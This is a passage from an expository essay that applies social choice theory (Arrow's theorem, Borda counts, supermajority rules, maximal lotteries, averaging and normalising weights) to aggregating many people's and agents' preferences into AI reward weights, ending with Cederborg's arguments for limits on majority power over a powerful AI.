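- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences the group always follows, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.

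Arrow proved that no voting method satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two options. A series of majority votes on reward changes violates the second condition, social ordering, and satisfies the other four.

Voting by distance limits the preferences agents can have, but the theorem's first condition still holds for X, Y and Z. Depending on where its ideal lies, an agent can rank these three options in any of the 13 possible ways, including ties, so all 2,197 combinations of rankings can occur. Voting on a single weight escapes the theorem because it rules out the troublesome combinations, but then the population can't consider a package that changes several weights together.

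In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) illustrate what Arrow's theorem means in practice by applying three well-known voting rules to the same 23 ballots. The options are labelled P, Q and R here.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | P | Q | R |
| 4 | P | R | Q |
| 9 | Q | R | P |
| 4 | R | P | Q |
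| 2 | R | Q | P |

Each of the three options wins under a different respectable voting rule. Instant runoff eliminates R, which has the fewest first-place votes, and P then beats Q by 12 to 11. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, elects R. Ranked pairs elects Q, because the majority preferences form a cycle (P beats Q, Q beats R, R beats P) and the rule drops the narrowest victory, P's win over Q.

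Majority voting still has a good claim to be the default. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2008) compares voting rules by how often they satisfy five standard conditions, including equal treatment of voters and of options, and independence of irrelevant alternatives. It finds that majority rule satisfies all five over a wider range of possible preferences than essentially any other rule. This is a reason to try majority voting first when nobody knows how the ideals are arranged, but it doesn't help a population whose majority preferences turn out to form a cycle.

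One remedy is to have voters grade each option, for example as good, fair or poor, instead of only ranking them. The option with the highest median grade wins. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. But the voters must mean roughly the same thing by "good", because a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies if their standards may differ widely. A human and a program might find it especially hard to agree on a common standard. Even with one, grades wouldn't settle the choice between X, Y and Z if each agent graded its nearest option good, the next fair and the last poor, because all three options would have a median of fair.

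### Requiring 64 per cent

A population can also stop cycles by making change harder. Requiring unanimous consent would prevent cycles, but it would also allow very few changes. Caplin and Nalebuff's *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988) notes that any lower threshold allows cycles if preferences can take any form, but proves that 64 per cent is enough to prevent them if voters' attitudes are sufficiently similar. Their *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991) shows that under such a rule no alternative can defeat the favourite option of the mean voter, whose ideal is the average of everyone's.

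For A, B and C, the average is equal weights, which can still lose under a 64 per cent rule. The list (0.2, 0.35, 0.45) beats it with two votes out of three, or 66.7 per cent. The cycle through X, Y and Z also remains, because each winner in it gets two votes out of three. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires voters' ideals to be spread smoothly, because A, B and C are three separate clumps with gaps between them.

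To see what smoothness does, replace the three agents with a large population whose ideals are spread evenly over the triangle between them. The average is still equal weights. Each voter supports the nearer of two options, so a straight line halfway between the options separates the two camps. If the challenger is very close to equal weights, this line runs almost through the centre of the triangle. The most lopsided line through the centre is parallel to one side. It cuts off a smaller triangle two thirds as tall as the whole, containing

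$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{4}{9}$$

of the voters. A challenger can therefore win at most the other five ninths, about 56 per cent. The voters in the middle have made the difference, since they divide between the camps where the corner voters moved as a block. With more weights the challenger's best share rises, but for populations spread this evenly it never exceeds $1 - 1/e$, about 63.2 per cent, which is where the 64 comes from.

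Without smoothness, the required threshold can be much higher. Joseph Greenberg worked out the worst case in 1979, and Crès and Ünver explain that it has one voter at each corner, as with A, B and C. If $n$ weights are free to vary, a stable option is guaranteed only if a change needs more than $n/(n+1)$ of the votes. That means more than two thirds for three weights, two of them free, and more than 90 per cent for ten weights, nine of them free.

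The rule may have worked in practice. *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice* (Coggins and Perali, 1998) found that the procedure Venice developed in 1268 to elect its doge used a supermajority that agrees with Caplin and Nalebuff's formula.

But a supermajority rule protects other weights besides the average. In the evenly spread population, weights of (0.30, 0.34, 0.36) can't be beaten at 64 per cent either, so the population may keep these or equal weights depending on where it started. The smoothness condition is an even bigger limitation here. A mixed population of people and programs would probably have clumps, especially if many of the programs were copies of one another. The 64 per cent rule offers no guarantee in that case, though agreement across such different groups would be the most impressive kind.

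### The Borda count and the unwanted option

Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed giving options points based on where each voter ranks them. With three options, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0. The totals always rank the options, though ties are possible, and here X, Y and Z tie on 3 points each. Suppose someone adds a fourth option, (0.5, 0.5, 0), which all three agents like less than X. First place is then worth 3 points.

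| Option | Points from A | Points from B | Points from C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Y | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

X wins outright, although nobody has changed their mind about X, Y or Z. Adding (0, 0.5, 0.5) instead would have made Y win, and adding (0.5, 0, 0.5) would have made Z win. The Borda count violates Arrow's last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives. It shifts power from whoever sets the order of votes to whoever writes the list of options.

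Some sensitivity to other options may be reasonable. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, describes a weaker independence condition that the Borda count meets. This condition lets the choice between two options depend on how many others each voter places between them. An agent that puts three options between X and Y may well care more about the difference than one that ranks X and Y side by side. But the number of options in between also depends on how many similar options someone chose to list.

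Some AI training already resembles a Borda count. In direct preference optimisation, developers train a language model on people's comparisons of answers without fitting a separate reward function. The Stanford chapter shows that, under certain assumptions, this favours answers with high Borda scores, where an answer's score is its chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. The chapter also warns that developers who sample some kinds of answer too often, such as long ones, change the voting rule without meaning to. The fourth option caused the same problem on a much smaller scale.

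### Answering a cycle with a lottery

Since X, Y and Z are in the same position relative to one another, it seems arbitrary to pick any of them. A maximal lottery draws one at random instead. Its odds come from a game in which two players each secretly name an option, and the player whose option would win a majority vote collects the margin of victory from the other. Anyone who always names X will lose to an opponent who names Y, as in rock-paper-scissors. The best strategy is to choose at random, with odds that no opponent can beat on average. The maximal lottery uses these odds, which are one third each for X, Y and Z.

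When the margins differ, the maximal lottery gives the options different probabilities. In the example from Conitzer and colleagues, P beats Q by 1 vote, Q beats R by 3, and R beats P by 7. The lottery chooses P with probability 3/11, Q with 7/11 and R with 1/11. An opponent who always names P beats Q by 1 vote with probability 7/11 and loses to R by 7 with probability 1/11, and so breaks even on average. Opponents who always name Q or R also break even.

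A maximal lottery selects the Condorcet winner with certainty if one exists. Adding equal weights as an option alongside X, Y and Z creates a Condorcet winner, because equal weights beat each of the three 2 to 1. It also reduces each agent's expected distance from its ideal from 0.42, under the lottery over X, Y and Z, to 0.36. But adding (0.2, 0.35, 0.45) as well leaves no Condorcet winner, so the lottery again chooses by chance.

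*Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (Heymann, 2025) applies this rule to AI training, building on a simple procedure that Brandl and Brandt published in 2024. An urn is filled with balls, with one colour for each option. In each round, two balls are drawn, a randomly chosen voter says which of the two options is better, and the loser is repainted in the winner's colour before both balls go back. Occasionally, a ball is recoloured at random. Under some technical assumptions, the average proportions of the colours approach the maximal lottery after many rounds, so nobody has to collect complete rankings or calculate any odds. Heymann replaced the urn with a neural network, so that the odds can also depend on what is known about the user, and tested the method on artificially generated data.

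Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues (*EGGROLL-IPO*, 2026) aimed for the same target when training a single language model on many contributors' preferences. Their method needs only one number from each contributor, which makes it practical to involve a large population. They argue that adding up preferences leads back to the Borda count, and that the maximal lottery is the only rule involving chance that satisfies Arrow's conditions. In controlled experiments that included cyclic preferences and irrelevant options, their method did better than a plain score of plus or minus one for each comparison. In both projects, people choose between the AI's outputs and do not vote on reward weights.

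Random answers suit a chatbot better than a search for moral principles. A chatbot that answers a controversial question many times can give each answer in proportion to its support. But if a population draws a winner at random in each of three scenarios, with equal odds for X, Y and Z, the chance that the same option wins all three is only one in nine. If it draws once and applies the result everywhere, the winner is the same in every scenario, but luck decided which option it was. Only the odds are stable across draws, and they reflect the fact that no option beats both of the others in majority votes.

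### Voting on the voting rule

The population could vote on which rule to use, but it would need a rule for that vote too. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this problem in 1962, and the regress has no obvious end. A, B and C know which winner each order of votes leads to, so if they vote on the order, they are voting on X, Y and Z again, and their majority preferences form the same cycle.

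*Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000), a working paper that became a journal article in 2004, studies how a group chooses its voting rule when voters don't know which issues will come up. Each voter knows only how likely each member of the group is to support a typical change, and wants to be on the winning side as often as possible. A rule is the number $s$ of votes that a change needs. The rule is self-stable if no other number has the support of $s$ or more voters, so a vote held under the rule would not replace it.

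If all voters are equally likely to support change and their number is odd, simple majority is the only self-stable rule. This holds even when each voter supports only one change in a hundred, because on any issue each voter is more likely to be in the larger group than in the smaller one, and so wants the larger group to win.

In more varied groups there may be no self-stable rule. Barbera and Jackson give an example with five voters. Three support half of all changes and want a change to need two votes. The fourth supports three eighths and prefers three votes, and the fifth supports three sixteenths and prefers four. If a change needs three votes, the first three voters can lower the requirement to two. If it needs two, the last two voters can raise the requirement to three. If it needs four, the first four can lower it to three, and everyone wants to move away from one and five. The group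 can go back and forth between two and three indefinitely. Barbera and Jackson show that this problem affects fewer than half of all possible societies, in a sense they make precise.

Their solution is a constitution with two rules, $s$ for ordinary decisions and $S$ for changing $s$. Simple majority for ordinary decisions combined with unanimity for changing the rule is self-stable in every society. There is always someone who doesn't want the ordinary threshold raised and someone who doesn't want it lowered, and under unanimity one objection blocks a change. California's constitution was not self-stable. School bonds needed two thirds of the vote, but changing that requirement took only a simple majority. In 2000 a proposition to lower the threshold to 55 per cent passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote.

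This stops the regress without really answering it. The test checks whether $s$ would survive a challenge under $S$, but not whether $S$ itself would survive one. A population could adopt two-level rules for its reward weights, but someone would still have to choose the upper level. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) adds the practical objection that whoever controls ordinary decisions, including those about budgets, appointments and emergencies, may be able to make the upper rule ineffective.

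Gafni also drops Barbera and Jackson's assumption that a rule counts every vote equally. Suppose that A, B and C decide by majority and that each is equally likely to favour or oppose any future change, independently of the others. Each gets its way three quarters of the time, because it loses only when both of the others disagree with it. Now B and C propose that either of them may pass a change alone and that A's vote no longer counts. B and C would still get their way three quarters of the time, so they are indifferent to the proposal and may vote for it. If they do, it passes 2 to 1. B can then use its vote alone to make itself dictator under the new rule.

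Gafni proves that, within a broad class of rules, only a dictatorship is sure to survive votes on itself when indifferent voters may vote either way like this. If indifferent voters instead keep the existing rule, majority voting would survive among these three, because no rule can give two agents their way more than three quarters of the time each. C might also foresee B's next move and refuse to help, and Gafni considers such forward-looking voters too. But surviving its own vote is poor evidence that a rule treats the voters well. A dictatorship also survives, because only the dictator's vote counts when the question is whether to keep the dictator.

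## What is lost when weights are averaged

A population can avoid voting cycles by averaging everyone's ideal weights instead of holding head-to-head votes. This gives A, B and C a weight of one third each. A single list of weights always ranks the options consistently, so no chair can steer the result by choosing the order of votes.

### Averaging 1.3 million people's weights

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks whom it should spare. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used about 18 million answers from 1.3 million visitors. They described each outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many pregnant women, doctors or dogs it involved and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. They estimated the weights that best explained each visitor's answers, then averaged the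 weights across all 1.3 million visitors. With one set of averaged weights, a car can score its options before a crash, when it wouldn't have time to poll a million separate models.

Averaging also removes the dependence on the voting rule, but only if disagreement is noise around a shared opinion. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that if one list of weights plus random noise describes the whole population, then the Borda count, plurality voting and most other familiar rules accept the same winner. This model does not fit A, B and C, who want different things rather than holding noisy versions of equal weights.

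The researchers tested the shortcut against a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models. The two methods chose the same option in 98.2 per cent of cases with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. But a Borda count with two options is a majority vote, so this close match does not show whether minorities got a fair share. The individual models were also rough. Visitors gave about 14 answers each, and in simulations even 30 answers per voter produced the right winner only 84.3 per cent of the time.

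### What a 30 per cent minority wins

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) worked out how the average treats a minority. They assumed two groups, each with members who all agree with one another. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow. Only the arrow's direction matters, because doubling all the weights doesn't change any choice. If the differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction, groups whose arrows are 90 degrees apart disagree about half of all choices, and groups 180 degrees apart disagree about all of them.

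If a majority of 70 per cent has the arrow (1, 0) and a minority of 30 per cent has the arrow (0, 1), the average is (0.7, 0.3). It points 23.2 degrees away from the majority's arrow, out of the 90 degrees between the two arrows, so the minority wins 25.8 per cent of the disputes. If the minority's arrow is instead 150 degrees from the majority's, at (−0.87, 0.5), the average is (0.44, 0.15). This is only 18.8 degrees from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins 18.8 out of 150, or 12.5 per cent.

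| Angle between the groups | Choices in dispute | Angle from majority to average | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |

The minority does worst when it disagrees most with the majority. If the two groups want nearly opposite things, averaging in the minority's weight vector mostly shortens the majority's vector, and a shorter vector pointing the same way leads to the same choices.

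How much this matters depends on the kind of disagreement. If nobody gives any feature a negative weight, two arrows can't be more than 90 degrees apart. The ideals of A and C are 54 degrees apart, and a 30 per cent minority at that angle would win 28.7 per cent of disputes, close to its share. The loss is severe only when some people want more of what others want less of, as they might with obedience to tradition or the enjoyment of hunting.

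### Exaggerated ballots

Those figures assume honest reports, but Feffer and colleagues also let each group report any arrow it liked. A group's payoff was the cosine similarity between the average and its own true arrow, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. A higher cosine means a smaller angle, so more decisions go the group's way. The researchers then looked for pure-strategy Nash equilibria, which are pairs of non-randomized reports where neither group can gain by changing only its own report.

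In the 90-degree case, the majority can report an arrow 25.4 degrees from its true one, on the side away from the minority. The average then lies exactly along the majority's true arrow, and the minority's share of disputes falls from 25.8 per cent to zero. The minority cannot counter this by changing its own report, which is already at right angles to the average, where it has the most effect on the average's direction. The larger group can always cancel the smaller group's influence this way, so it wins every dispute wherever a pure-strategy equilibrium exists.

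With a 30 per cent minority, a stable set of reports exists as long as the angle between the two groups is below 154.6 degrees. Beyond that, the groups are so nearly opposed that whenever the majority shifts its reports to one side to cancel the minority's influence, the minority does better by shifting its own to the other side, so the reports never settle. For a minority of nearly half, the limit falls towards 90 degrees.

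Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group don't need to coordinate if they know the size of each group and the direction of the average. Real groups are less united, though, and exaggerating would be harder for people who answer questions about car crashes than for people who state their weights directly.

A, B and C can each bring the average closer to their ideal by naming only their favourite feature. If A reports (1, 0, 0) instead of its true ideal of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the average moves from equal weights to (0.47, 0.23, 0.30), and its distance from A's ideal falls from 0.36 to 0.25. If all three do this, the average returns to equal weights, and none of them can gain by switching back to an honest report. The outcome is the same as under honest voting, but three voters who each cared about only one feature would have cast the same ballots. This is a serious loss for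 a procedure meant to find out what a population values.

### Medians and random dictators

A median is harder to manipulate than an average. If a population sets a single weight at the median of everyone's ideals, a voter whose ideal is below the median can move it only by reporting a number above it, which pushes the result further from that voter's ideal. For A, B and C, the median is 0.3 for each of the three weights: own gain, equality and harm avoided. These add up to 0.9 rather than 1, so the population has to scale each one up to a third.

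Scaling gives voters a reason to lie again, because each median now affects all three final weights. If A reports (0.65, 0.25, 0.1), the median for equality drops to 0.25 and the scaled result is (0.353, 0.294, 0.353). This is 0.354 from A's true ideal, compared with 0.356 if A reports honestly. The gain is tiny, but it means the method no longer guarantees that lying never helps.

Taking medians does not help a united minority either. When 70 per cent of voters report the same list of weights, every median equals the majority's number, so the minority loses every dispute even if everybody is honest. Feffer and colleagues note that this result is arguably worse than that of averaging.

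Random dictatorship treats the minority better. It applies the weights of one randomly drawn member of the population to everyone. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's report matters only if they are drawn, and then it alone sets the weights. A 30 per cent minority has a 30 per cent chance of deciding. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, who studied such methods in the 1970s, nevertheless found them unattractive because they leave too much to chance. A single draw lets one group decide everything. A fresh draw for each decision would let the minority win about 30 per cent of disputes, but the population would then have no settled values.

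The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, covers voting rules that always pick a single winner without using chance, accept any rankings the voters may have, and allow at least three options to win. Under any such rule, either one voter dictates the result or a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

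The earlier cycle contains an example. If A, B and C vote first between X and Y, and then between the winner and Z, honest voting elects Z, which is B's last choice. B can get a better result by voting for X in the first round, although it prefers Y, because X wins that round and then beats Z. The theorem does not apply to the median of a single weight, which assumes single-peaked preferences, or to random dictatorship, which uses chance.

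### Adding up rewards without a common unit

Harsanyi gave the best argument for averaging in 1955, and it is separate from his argument about the impartial observer. Suppose that every person, and the group as a whole, judges risky options by their expected utility. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem states that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, apart from a constant:

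$$W = a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2 + \dots + a_n u_n$$

A coin toss shows why. One option gives two people utilities of (1, 0), another gives them (0, 1), and a third gives them (0.5, 0.5). If a coin decides between the first two, each person expects 0.5 and is indifferent between the toss and the third option, so the group must be indifferent too. The group values the toss at the average of its two possible results, so it must value (0.5, 0.5) halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1). A weighted sum does this, but a rule based only on the worst-off person's utility does not, because it assigns 0.5 to the equal option and 0 to the other two. People who prefer a guaranteed equal outcome to a gamble that leaves someone with nothing will reject the premise that the group must be indifferent when each person is, as Rawls's followers probably would.

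If every member's utility is a weighted sum of the same features, the group's utility is too, and its feature weights are a weighted average of the members' weights. As long as every $a_i$ is positive, the group also respects any preference that all its members share. But the theorem doesn't determine the size of each $a_i$, and utilities have no natural unit that would determine it.

In the river example, changing the unit can change which draw wins. When A, B and C score the two draws by their ideal weights, A prefers the heavy draw by 0.12, while B and C prefer the light one by 0.15 and 0.27, so the light draw wins by 0.30. If all of A's weights are multiplied by four, A still makes the same choices, so no observer could tell the difference. But A's preference for the heavy draw now counts as 0.48, and the heavy draw wins.

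Making every list add up to 1 prevents this, but there are other ways to normalise. One is to give each agent's best available option a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0. With just two options, adding up those scores is the same as taking a majority vote, so choosing how to scale the scores can amount to choosing a voting rule.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, faced the same problem with moral theories instead of people. They wanted to train an AI that is unsure which theory is right, and treated its confidence in each theory as that theory's share of an imaginary electorate. If one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second will outweigh the first. Under their principle of proportional say, a theory's influence should depend only on its share of the electorate.

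They tried to achieve this with variance normalisation, which divides each voter's preferences by how widely they typically spread. For a voter $i$ with share $p_i$, an option $x$ receives

$$p_i \, \frac{Q_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $Q_i(x)$ is how good the voter expects the option to be in the long run, $\mu_i$ is the voter's average over the options available, and $\sigma_i$ is the square root of the variance across options, averaged over all the situations that arise. Voters therefore keep more influence in the situations they care about most.

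Suppose two voters, A and B, have equal shares and disagree in two scenarios, each with two options. A's scores lie 1 above and below the average in the first scenario and 3 above and below it in the second. B's lie 2 above and below it in both. After normalisation, A has a strength of 0.45 in the first scenario and 1.34 in the second, while B has a strength of 1 in both. Each voter wins one dispute, which seems fair.

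But $\sigma_i$ depends on the range of scenarios. Adding a third scenario, in which the first voter's scores lie 6 above and below the average and the opponent's still lie 2 above and below, lowers the first voter's strength in the second scenario to 0.77. This reverses the result in the second scenario, although neither voter's preferences there have changed. An organiser who normalises this way could make a supposedly scenario-invariant principle appear or disappear just by adding scenarios.

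Ecoffet and Lehman's other method, Nash voting, gives each voter a budget to spend on votes for or against actions over a series of decisions. The voters learn how to spend it by competing with one another. This needs no common unit, but each voter may put its whole budget on its favourite, and then a good compromise that is nobody's favourite can't win. If A, B and C voted this way on X, Y, Z and equal weights, equal weights would lose despite being everyone's second choice. A voter with little at stake also has no reason to spend less than one with a lot at stake. Ecoffet and Lehman often found it hard to reach a stable equilibrium, too.

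In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) avoided units by ranking policies, which are complete plans for what to do in every situation. An agent's rating of a policy is the fraction of all possible policies that the agent likes less. Multiplying the agent's rewards by four doesn't change this fraction. Because there are infinitely many policies, the researchers measured the fraction as a share of the volume of a space in which every point stands for a policy.

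They proved that there is always a policy that every agent prefers to at least $1/e$, or about 37 per cent, of the alternatives. The 63 per cent figure behind the 64 per cent rule comes from the same geometry of slicing a shape through its centre. The guaranteed share is low because it has to hold in the worst case. In a given case, their algorithm looks for the policy that every agent prefers to the largest possible share of the alternatives. They also adapted a rule that lets any 30 per cent of the agents veto roughly the 30 per cent of policies they like least.

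In one experiment, an inspector could check only one of five warehouses at a time. Each of five agents cared about a different warehouse, and their rewards had different scales. Adding up the raw rewards led to a policy that nearly ignored one agent, with a Gini index of 0.44, where 0 means that all five did equally well. The highest-floor method and a Borda count based on volumes both reduced the index to 0.02.

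Ratings by volume don't record how strongly agents care about a policy, which raw rewards are at least meant to do. A policy that mildly annoys one agent may have the same rank for that agent as a policy that ruins another agent has for the other. The ratings also depend on which policies are possible, much as a Borda count depends on which options are listed.

### When one reward is fitted to everyone

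Noothigattu and colleagues estimated each person's weights before averaging them. Developers of language models usually skip that step and fit one reward to everybody's comparisons at once. In Ge and colleagues' linear social choice model, the voters' rewards and the fitted reward are weighted sums of the same features, and the fitting penalises every disagreement with a voter's comparison.

The usual method of fitting a reward fails two standards, as does a broad family of similar methods. The first, Pareto optimality, is Arrow's condition that a preference shared by every voter must prevail. The second, pairwise majority consistency, requires the fitted reward to reproduce the majority's ranking whenever the majority preferences form a ranking without cycles and some weighted sum can produce it. The failure of Pareto optimality is surprising because every standard voting rule respects unanimous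 preferences.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain it with a single voter and three options. The voter's weights are (0.1, 1), so the second feature matters ten times as much as the first. To put numbers on their example, let the options K, L and M score (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). The voter ranks K first, M second and L last. Suppose the fitted weights must form a vector of length 1. K differs from both L and M by a large amount, almost entirely in the first feature, while L and M differ so little that ranking them wrongly barely worsens the fit. The best fit is therefore very close to (1, 0), which puts L above M, contrary to the voter's ranking.

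Ordinary fitting sets no fixed limit on the length of the weight vector, but disagreement between voters does, because large weights increase the loss whenever some voters disagree with them. Within that limit, the fit mainly matches long or frequent comparisons and may get a short one wrong even if every voter agrees on it. If the voters are principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as Hollender and Kraiczy treat them, an answer that is less helpful and more toxic than another could still earn a higher reward.

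Averaging known weights can't overturn a unanimous preference. If every voter's weights score M above L, the averaged weights do too. Unanimity is lost only when someone tries to infer a common set of weights directly from comparisons.

Ge and colleagues also designed a method that passes both tests. It builds a ranking from the top down. For each place, it considers the options that some set of weights could put there without overruling a unanimous preference, and chooses the one that beats the most others by majority. The method works only if a weighted sum can produce each voter's ranking.

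Two papers from 2026 examine remedies closer to current practice. Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible reward models don't guarantee a fix, since polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of a fixed width can still contradict a unanimous preference. Better data can help. A fitted weighted sum respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal length. Pairwise majority consistency still fails, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is always desirable. With two groups at 51 and 49 per cent, it would require the fitted reward to follow the larger group entirely, so the minority may be better off without it. A small shift in numbers would also make the reward follow the other group entirely.

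Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, allowed each option a small correction on top of its weighted sum, and calculated the smallest total correction that would satisfy both standards. Corrections to known options don't help in judging new ones, so they designed a second method that keeps the weighted sum as accurate as possible. On a set of real preference data, the second method broke the two standards 16 per cent less often than the usual fit. They also found a wrong value in Ge and colleagues' proof, which can be corrected without changing the result.

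### Weights that change with the context

A population might reasonably want its weights to depend on the situation. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) shows that such weights can also override a unanimous preference. In its example, a firefighting robot can save either a room full of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. The robot combines two moral theories, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

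| Theory | Left room | Right room | Fixed weight | Adjusted weight for the right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by consequences alone | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Uses moral rules, and consequences where no rule applies | 4 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.87 |

The left room ranks higher under both theories, and with fixed weights it wins by 2.2 to 1.2. But the robot has little computing power, so it can't predict consequences reliably. The rule in favour of rescuing the patient needs no predictions. Szabo and Modgil therefore give the rule-based theory more weight when the robot judges the right room. This raises the right room's score to 2.61, so it beats the left room even though it ranks lower under both theories.

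They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined. In a well-known case, the University of California, Berkeley admitted men at a higher rate than women overall, although women had the higher rate in four of the six largest departments. Women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to enter. Szabo and Modgil don't consider the robot's choice a mistake, because they think requiring unanimity here would ignore how reliable each judgement is.

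If they are right, a search for scenario-invariant weights could miss the correct answer. No fixed positive weights on the two theories would send the robot to the right room, however a population chose them. The population would instead have to look for an invariant rule that sets the weights.

Their example is less convincing than the general point. Predictions about the left room are unreliable under both theories, so both lose influence there equally, their shares stay at 0.6 and 0.4, and the left room's score doesn't fall. The right room wins because the theory that gave it a zero loses most of its influence over that room alone. It would be more natural to mark down the doubtful predictions and leave the weights as they are. Weights can also change between scenarios without overriding a unanimous preference, as long as the same weights apply to every option within a scenario. For example,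 a population could give harm avoidance more weight in a famine than in a dispute over water.

Some moral views can't be expressed as weights on single outcomes. A person may believe that a 30 per cent minority should win 30 per cent of disputes, which doesn't settle any particular dispute. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call such priorities inseparable, because what they require in one case depends on what happens in the others. Their examples include proportionality and equal treatment. They prove that the most strongly inseparable priorities cannot be detected from case-by-case comparisons, even by an analyst who suspects that they exist. Even if everyone in a population believed in proportional shares, votes on outcomes in a thousand scenarios might not reveal that agreement, whereas votes on whole decision rules could.

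## The case for limits on what a vote may decide

Anyone who thinks a minority should win its share of disputes already wants a limit on majorities. A stronger view is that some results have no authority over the people they harm, no matter how stable the result or how fair the count. Thomas Cederborg has argued for this view with three thought experiments about a powerful AI that takes its goals from billions of people. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) assumes that the AI knows exactly what everyone wants, so any harm must come from how it combines their wishes.

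### A majority with a mild wish to do harm

Suppose that 51 per cent of a population form a solid majority, meaning that they agree on everything put to the vote. Other things being equal, they mildly prefer that the remaining 49 per cent suffer as much as possible. Their favourite outcome includes this suffering and beats every alternative by 51 to 49. It is therefore the Condorcet winner, so every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, including the maximal lottery, chooses it.

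As a reward change, this would put a negative weight on the welfare of the 49 per cent. The same majority would vote for it in the river, shipwreck and hospital scenarios, whatever the order of the votes, so it would qualify as a scenario-invariant principle. A rule requiring 64 per cent of the vote would stop this majority, but not a majority of 65 per cent.

Cederborg points out that voting theorists developed the Condorcet criterion for ordinary elections, where winners face courts, constitutions and the risk of civil war. Under those conditions, a majority with only a weak preference for persecuting a minority would give up the persecution rather than fight for it. With a sufficiently powerful AI, the same majority could persecute the minority without risk to itself.

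The example works only if the majority is very united. In a population of 100, the minority of 49 needs only two more votes to win. If any two members of the majority care more about water than about cruelty, the minority can offer them water in exchange for their support. The rest of the majority may then make a better offer, which would probably lead to a cycle. Cederborg suggests that solid majorities could be more common than they seem, because many people may want to share the majority's values.

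Another defence is to count how strongly people feel. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a 2016 online encyclopedia entry on Yudkowsky's proposal, says CEV need not be a majority vote, since a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Vegans, for example, wouldn't have to seize control of the AI to protect animals, because few other people would strongly want to hurt them. If each of the 51 gains 0.01 from the cruelty and each of the 49 loses 100, the total gain is 0.51 and the total loss is 4,900. Adding up utilities would therefore reject the cruelty, but it requires a common unit for measuring different people's gains and losses.

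### One person against billions

Variance normalisation supplies a unit by dividing each person's scores by how widely they spread. Cederborg imagines a man called Bob who gives one outcome the highest possible score and every other outcome the lowest. If there are $N$ possible outcomes and Bob's scores are 1 and 0, their standard deviation is $\sqrt{N-1}/N$. After normalisation, his favourite stands

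$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{N-1}} \approx \sqrt{N}$$

above everything else. An ordinary person who gives half the outcomes a 1 and the other half a 0 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so for that person a good outcome stands only 2 above a bad one.

Bob therefore outvotes the people against him whenever $\sqrt{N}$ is more than about twice their number. With ten outcomes he outvotes one person, with a hundred he outvotes five, and with ten thousand he outvotes fifty. To outvote eight billion people he needs about $2.6 \times 10^{20}$ outcomes. Cederborg's AI has more than that to choose from, because it is choosing which AI should succeed it. In one family of designs, each person's delegate gets between 0 and $10^{20}$ votes, so there are about $10^{40}$ ways to allot votes to just two people.

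Bob's power comes from the number of outcomes on the list, so he doesn't need to feel more strongly than anyone else. The example is a good objection to applying the method to an enormous, finely divided set of options, but a weak one when a population chooses among ten lists of reward weights, where he would have little power. Cederborg also thinks the method is much safer where Ecoffet and Lehman used it, for weighing moral theories against one another. Someone weighing theories usually considers only a few actions, and rarely believes in a theory that favors outcomes because they are bad by the standards of the others.

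### Bargaining against a random draw

The 51 per cent could ignore the minority because they were certain to win. One version of CEV removes this certainty by adapting an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He proposed in 2009 that a person torn between moral theories imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates. In this version of CEV, every human being has a delegate instead. The delegates negotiate and vote believing that one randomly drawn ballot will decide the outcome, although no draw takes place. The majority would then see a 49 per cent chance of losing everything, so it would readily give up a cruelty worth 0.01 to it.

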